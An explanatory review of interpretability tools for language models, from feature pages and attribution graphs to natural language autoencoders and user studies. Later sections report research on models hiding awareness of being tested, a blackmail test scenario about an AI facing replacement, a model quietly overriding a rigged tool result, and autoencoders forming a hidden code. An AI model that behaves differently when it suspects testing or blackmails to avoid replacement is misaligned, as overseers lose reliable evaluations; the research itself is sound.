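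Users can also type their own sentence and see how strongly the feature responds to each token. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes this live test as crucial, because the examples with the strongest responses can mislead. In its demonstration, a feature that appears to be about Star Wars responds to both names in a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine.

Steering tests what a feature does, as opposed to what it responds to. The software adds a multiple α of the feature's direction *d*ᵢ to the activation while the model writes:

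*h*′ = *h* + α*d*ᵢ

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The user then compares the text with and without the change.

By November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page offered a search over 50 million features and other directions, and more than five terabytes of data. The site's models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That month it also added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

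### When the label fits only the strongest examples

The Texas description fits the ten strongest examples well. All ten are on the token "Tex", although two of them are people called Tex. Further down the page, the feature responds to other things:

| Token | Word it belongs to | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amer | Amerithrax (an anthrax investigation) | 18.0 |
| tex | texter (someone sending a text message) | 17.5 |
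| Californ | Californians | 12.8 |
| Colomb | Colombians | 8.6 |
| Texans | Texans | 5.9 |
| Veget | Vegetarians | 5.9 |

The "Texans" row is the most revealing. When the tokenizer keeps that word whole, the feature responds about as weakly as it does to the start of "Vegetarians". In a sentence about the Texas Longhorns football team, it responds most strongly to "Longh", not "Texas". A better description of the feature would be "the first piece of a split word, especially 'Tex' or the start of a name for a people". Most of the tokens it promotes are word endings, which supports this description. A user could check it by testing sentences that mention Texas only in whole tokens. Searching for text about Texas with this feature would miss many mentions of the state and also return articles about texting.

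### How accurate are automatic descriptions?

With millions of features, people have to leave most of the labelling to language models. Neuronpedia's older labelling method concentrated on the tokens where a feature was strongest. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that this method labelled "citation numbers", although the next token in every example was "8" and the feature apparently served to predict it. Neuronpedia's newer method also shows the labelling model the tokens that come next and the tokens the feature promotes, and it labelled the same feature "say 8". Lin warns that the newer method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts.

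A common way to score a feature's description is to test whether a model can use it to predict where the feature activates. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from its strongest examples, then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new texts activate the neuron. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score for 100 neurons from an ordinary transformer was 0.565, which confirms that single neurons are hard to describe. Neurons from a transformer designed to keep only a few neurons active at once averaged 0.866.

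This test is easier than it sounds because it picks active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. On the Texas page, the strongest example would be about nine times as likely to appear as the weakest, so a description that fails on weak examples could still score well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports lower scores when the test uses random examples, although its features still did better than the alternatives it tried. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's examples by meaning before describing them, and the resulting descriptions predict how strongly the neuron activates better than a single description does.

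Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may not predict its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Two features respond to the word "green" and have similar pages. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other leaves it as "Green". The second feature connects mainly to later features for colour codes, and suppressing it changes the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

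Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank that feature first, scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given each feature's top-activating texts, and 0.446 when also given the promoted tokens. Adding a list of the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the results suggest that the usual contents of a feature page are a poor guide to what steering will do.

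### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a test much like the randomisation checks on salience maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, the descriptions and reconstructions scored about as well as those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, and it still did nearly as well as a fully trained one.

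These results don't prove that features from trained models are meaningless. Even a random network gives different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can probably find easily described features for single words in it. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that a method has found what the model learned. They recommend always including a random network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. *Position* (2025) defends a narrower use of sparse autoencoders, as a way to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, each of which then needs its own test.

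An intervention is a stronger test than a description score. A random network can't name the capital of Texas, so if changing a feature changes which capital a trained model names, the feature must be connected to something the model learned.

### How an attribution graph is made

A feature page covers one feature across many texts. An attribution graph covers one prompt and shows how features affect each other and the next token. The method of Ameisen and colleagues has six steps.

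1. Train a replacement for part of the model. The MLP is the small network in each layer that processes each token separately. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

2. Correct the replacement for one prompt. The software adds whatever the transcoder got wrong as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. It also fixes the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the software has added the difference, so the match doesn't prove that the two work in the same way.

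3. Calculate the direct effects. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

   effect(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

   where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection.

4. Prune the graph. The full version can have millions of connections, so the software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output.

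5. Group the remaining features by hand into supernodes, such as "Texas".

6. Test the result by changing features in the original model.

The loss for the cross-layer transcoder is

Σ over layers of ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ over features of tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

Here *y* is an MLP's real output, *ŷ* is the prediction, *d*ᵢ contains all the directions in which feature *i* writes, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately strong one, so the penalty mostly limits how many features are active.

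Without the corrections in step 2, the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched that model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

Made-up numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin" show how steps 3 and 4 work:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
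| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.8 |

The total input is 4.0, and a fifth of it is unexplained. The "Texas" feature supplies half. If a "Dallas" feature supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The software adds up all such paths to decide which nodes to keep. In one real example, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors. A looser setting raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to read.

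Grouping features requires judgement, because they are often narrower or broader than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they included a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name, because it seemed to play the right role in that prompt. They tried grouping features automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

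### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses both reasoning and a shortcut.

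The researchers finalized their labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California. They found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the model might stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the inserted state.

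Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. It lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44.1% to 8.7% and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 30.3%. To get this result, they had to multiply the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original strength. Changes that large show that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much it contributes compared with the shortcut when the model runs normally.

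### Circuit-tracer and its interface

Anthropic released circuit-tracer in May 2025 so that other people could make these graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits participants in its fellowship programme with leading the project. The browser interface has four linked panes:

- The full graph, with a control for how heavily to prune it.
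- The nodes that most affect the selected node, and those it most affects.
- The selected feature's top-activating texts and promoted tokens, with a box for the user's own label.
- A smaller graph of the nodes the user has pinned and grouped.

The software runs on a user's own computer or through Neuronpedia, where it needs no programming. Users type a prompt and get a graph within seconds. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, explains that in August 2025 the site added steering from the graph page for Gemma-2 2B. Suppressing "Texas" in the Dallas graph made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls such results strong evidence for the hypothesis but not proof. At that time, graphs for the larger Qwen3-4B could cover only 64 tokens.

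Someone has to train transcoders for a model before anyone can study it with circuit-tracer. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, which a user published from a copy of the code, lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion weights. An August 2025 joint review by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, found that several groups had reproduced many of the original results on small models. It also found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than single-layer ones, which take less computing to train, but the difference was not dramatic.

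The *LM Transparency Tool*, from Meta in 2024, had already drawn a graph of the path from a prompt to a prediction, using the model's own attention heads and neurons. It works backwards from the predicted token and keeps only the connections whose contribution is above a threshold. Clicking a connection shows which attention head was responsible, and clicking an MLP lists the neurons that contributed most. The method is about 100 times faster than the usual one, which changes each part of the model in turn and measures the effect.

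In one example, a small model predicts the end year of a war that began in 1732, and the graph leads to an MLP that promotes numbers above 32. Because the tool uses the original model, it needs no transcoders and produces no error nodes. But its users have to interpret ordinary neurons, most of which have no clear meaning. The paper also reports no interventions to test the paths.

### What the graphs miss

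In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. The transcoder probably fails here because it was trained on little such text. This failure is a serious problem for anyone studying attacks on a model.

Attribution graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because the attention weights are held fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show that an attention head found it by matching the two uses of "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified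 1945 as the right answer.

Newer graphs partly explain attention. In July 2025, Anthropic's interpretability journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, published a method that explains attention through pairs of features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could make graphs with attention nodes, using work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Selecting an attention node lists the features that made the model attend from one position to another. At launch in April 2026, attention nodes worked only for Qwen3-1.7B.

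The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. The researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, to find these features.

Predictions from the graphs are only moderately accurate. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over later layers. Long chains of reasoning in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

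Each graph also covers a single calculation. The joint review points out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders break this structure into many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues could test those features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled several of them from text examples. They had labelled one feature as covering any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Most concepts, such as refusal, can't be tested this way because they have no complete list of cases.

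Reading a graph is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that it takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate the labelling and grouping, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma-2 2B. A long agent transcript is still far too much to read this way.

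Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. The published examples come from the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did.

Some researchers now try to avoid the replacement by training models that are easier to read. The neurons that scored 0.866 in *Sparse Transformer* needed no separate autoencoder. Neuronpedia also has a viewer for an OpenAI model in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to follow. That model was trained only on Python code, and Lin and colleagues warn users to be careful with the viewer because nobody has fully validated it. Neither approach helps with models already trained in the ordinary way.

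## Descriptions of activations in words

Users have to work out for themselves what a feature means from its feature page, and an attribution graph can take hours to read. Other tools turn an activation directly into text, so a user who clicks a token gets a list of words, the answer to a question or a short description. This text is quick to read, but the user can't tell from it alone whether it is true.

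### The logit lens and its relatives

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's own output step to the activation *h* from an earlier layer:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*h*))

Here norm rescales the activation, and the matrix *W*_U turns it into a score for each token. The highest-scoring token is the one the model would predict next if the remaining layers left the activation unchanged.

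*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a browser tool that applies the lens to copies of a model saved during training. It displays a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token, and a slider moves through the saved copies. After "The capital of Japan is the city of", the lens's top prediction for the fully trained Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, is "business" at layer 3, "capital" at layer 4 and "Tokyo" at layers 5 and 6. Moving the slider shows that the model learned this unevenly. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, lost that place for most of the next stretch of training, and was top in only 10 of the 38 copies.

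The logit lens assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the final layer. This is often wrong, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the method as often brittle. Their tuned lens uses a linear correction trained separately for each layer. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that LensLapse, which reproduces the logit lens exactly, is therefore also unreliable in the middle layers.

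The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, calculates its correction from gradients. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it as

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J h*))

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token *t* affects the last layer at *t* or any later token *t*′. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. Because the derivative includes later tokens, the lens can detect words that the model is not about to output. Anthropic explains that the lens links each word in Claude's vocabulary to a pattern of internal activity that makes the word more likely to appear at some point.

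When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. It also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness". The method can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. If "reward" and "bias" appear together, the user has to guess whether the model expects a reward or a penalty for bias.

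### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions in full sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The user's question follows one or more placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

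*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracles trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation.

One test used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle can't have copied it from there. But Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information.

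*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when the researchers pushed for specifics. It also identifies a problem it calls text inversion, in which an oracle trained to recover nearby words may answer correctly by recovering those words and working from the text, as any reader could. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced the vagueness with training questions about reasoning the target model had not yet written down, but their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

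### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and the user has to know what to ask. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, avoids both requirements. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token's embedding and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

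loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output, and the software first scales every activation to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so a score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

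In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. The reconstructor continues training on these new descriptions. After both stages, the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

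The loss does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The first stage and a penalty for drifting too far from it prevent this. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the meaning of the words.

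Neuronpedia offers an interactive version for several open models. The method takes a lot of compute because each activation needs a description of up to about 500 tokens. Describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which includes most agent runs.

### Russian replies, a wrong tool result and an edited rhyme

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian with "champagne" in place of "vodka". Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would switch to and almost never any other.

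This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence, since the examples exist whether or not the verbaliser is reliable, and the search could have found none. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

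In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 already active on the original problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is based on the descriptions alone, since the graph doesn't test it.

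The rhyme experiment tests a description by changing it. The prompt asks for a couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit", the word with which the model would end the next one. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and put both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

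*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The paper reports a success rate of roughly 50%, although a figure note in its appendix gives the rate only as below 80%.

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, since a strong push towards "mouse" might work whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment partly addresses this doubt. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave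 odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit contained no odd numbers for the model to repeat. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, without mentioning its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

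To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. An AI judge decided whether each description referred to a test, and one that did was enough for the transcript to count as showing awareness of a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when the belief should. They first compared tests with real use. The measure counted the model as aware of being tested in 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was also low in real conversations flagged as harmful, which look more like safety tests. But it was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never voiced any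 suspicion.

The comparison is convincing for evaluations with high rates, but 5% is an unreliable dividing line because two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 13%. Counting a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also magnifies small error rates. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

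The second check was steering, in which the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. This shows that the verbaliser can detect that direction when someone adds it, which is easier than detecting a suspicion the model formed by itself. For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, but several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

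Together, the checks make it likely that the measure tracks something related to testing. This may be weaker than a belief that the model is being tested, because the judge counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a well-known programming benchmark. A model can recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested, let alone changing its behaviour as a result.

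The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

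The Jacobian lens provides some independent support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's activations during safety tests, and that removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

### False details

Users can check a description's claims about the input text, and many of these claims are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were right more often than names and quotations.

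Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Where one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, for example, a description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These percentages probably overstate how many claims were false, because a true claim about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative. A second model that saw only the description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 96.6% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the autoencoder.

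When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The training reward helps explain why, since the wrong Korean king's name works as well as the right one if the reconstructor has learned to associate any Korean king with Korean history. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

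In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the details matter by changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most of the cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the information. In a toy setting where every fact was known, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to rely on false statements as a private code in all five standard training runs. Translating the descriptions into French would not expose this code, because the translation would contain the same false statements.

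Claims about what a model believes or intends matter most for safety, but they are harder to check than claims about a text. The error rates above give little indication of how often such claims are wrong.

### Do repetition and a second method solve the problem?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirm important findings by another method. They found that true claims recur more often than false ones, but how much recurrence helps depends on how often false claims recur too. If a quarter of all claims are true, and 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones recur, only half of the recurring claims are true. A systematic mistake will also tend to repeat, because neighbouring activations are similar and go through the same verbaliser.

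Bauer and colleagues tested a related idea on activation oracles asked to name a secret word. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left an answer for only 19% of the questions. Each question also had one short answer that could be checked. Agreement between ten descriptions of a model's motives would show that the verbaliser is consistent, but without known correct answers, nobody can measure how often those descriptions are wrong.

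The more useful part of the advice is to confirm a description by a second method. This worked for the Russian replies, where the training data provided evidence for the guess taken from the description. There is no comparable record for checking a belief. The closest substitute is the controls for awareness of being tested, which support comparisons between groups of transcripts much better than claims about a single transcript.

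Better training can reduce the false details. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On one Gemma model, unsupported claims fell from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions stayed about as useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge near the end of training to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Both teams measured improvement by comparing claims with the text, so neither result shows that claims about beliefs became more accurate.

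Bazzani and Mossing also found good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that a model contains but doesn't output. Qwen3-8B usually identified an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions were less useful for finding out why the model made a mistake. On a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, scores stopped rising after the first 100 training steps, and none of the improvements to the method helped.

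*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could predict which edits to ordinary prompts would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". Across many such edits, Claude predicted no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A user who wants to know whether the parameter names misled Gemma will learn more by renaming them and running the prompt again than by reading the descriptions.

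## What people conclude from the displays

An accurate display can still leave someone with a false belief about the model. User studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people like the tool, meaning they rate it as clear, useful or easy. The second is whether they trust the model or its explanations, for example enough to put the model to use. The third is whether they are right about the model, which researchers test using tasks with known answers, such as predicting the model's output on a new input or finding a fault planted in its data.

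Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tables by asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables, and a method that explains predictions using prototypes, or typical examples, helped people predict the effect of changing an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

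*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks a user's conclusion. The user writes down what a chart seems to show, a language model turns this into a testable statement, and the software draws a new chart suited to it. In one demonstration, a user concludes from a scatter plot that blood pressure raises the predicted severity of diabetes in most patients, and the new chart shows that it doesn't. Of 25 online participants, 84% called the added charts very helpful. But when participants had missed an error on the original chart, they caught it on the new one only 56% of the time. Some of them might have caught it by looking at the original chart again, and the study had no comparison group to test this.

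### Data scientists who trusted what they misread

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns over $50,000. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its charts show exactly what it computes. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of them, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

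For one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned to associate 38 with a high income, and the charts showed a sharp peak at that age. Only four participants questioned the peak. Another participant didn't know the reason for it but concluded that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. The chart described the model accurately, but the participant treated a fact about the model as a fact about incomes, and a more faithful explanation method would not have prevented that mistake.

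The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. All of them had access to a tutorial, but depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately explain what its score axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. About two thirds still leaned towards deploying the model. Some participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features looked the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but the researchers found no difference in their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model.

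### Explanations that lowered accuracy

Explanations can also make people worse at predicting a model's output. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed photographs to 150 online workers, told them that an image classifier had labelled each one wrongly, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. Workers who also saw five salience maps of each photograph were right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for workers without maps. In a second, stricter experiment, both groups judged the same 200 photographs and nobody could be in both groups. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

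The maps did the most harm when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things or had relied on the surroundings, for instance by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" with no curtain in sight. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% for the first kind of error and from 59% to 41% for the other. The maps seemed to help a little when the classifier had used only part of an object or the wrong object, but those differences could be due to chance.

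The task itself may explain some of the harm. The four other options were random picks from 1,000 labels, so a worker could often succeed by choosing the label that best matched the photograph, without thinking about the classifier. Seeing five maps at once may have distracted workers from this strategy. The experiments are good evidence that these maps did not help people anticipate errors, but weaker evidence that people understood the classifier better without them.

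*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop among 119 practitioners who averaged more than three years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same census data, such as which change to a person's record would flip the prediction.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) |
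| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation tool | 25 | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Static charts, additive model | 24 | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Static charts, SHAP | 25 | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 22 | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool (interactive) | 23 | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

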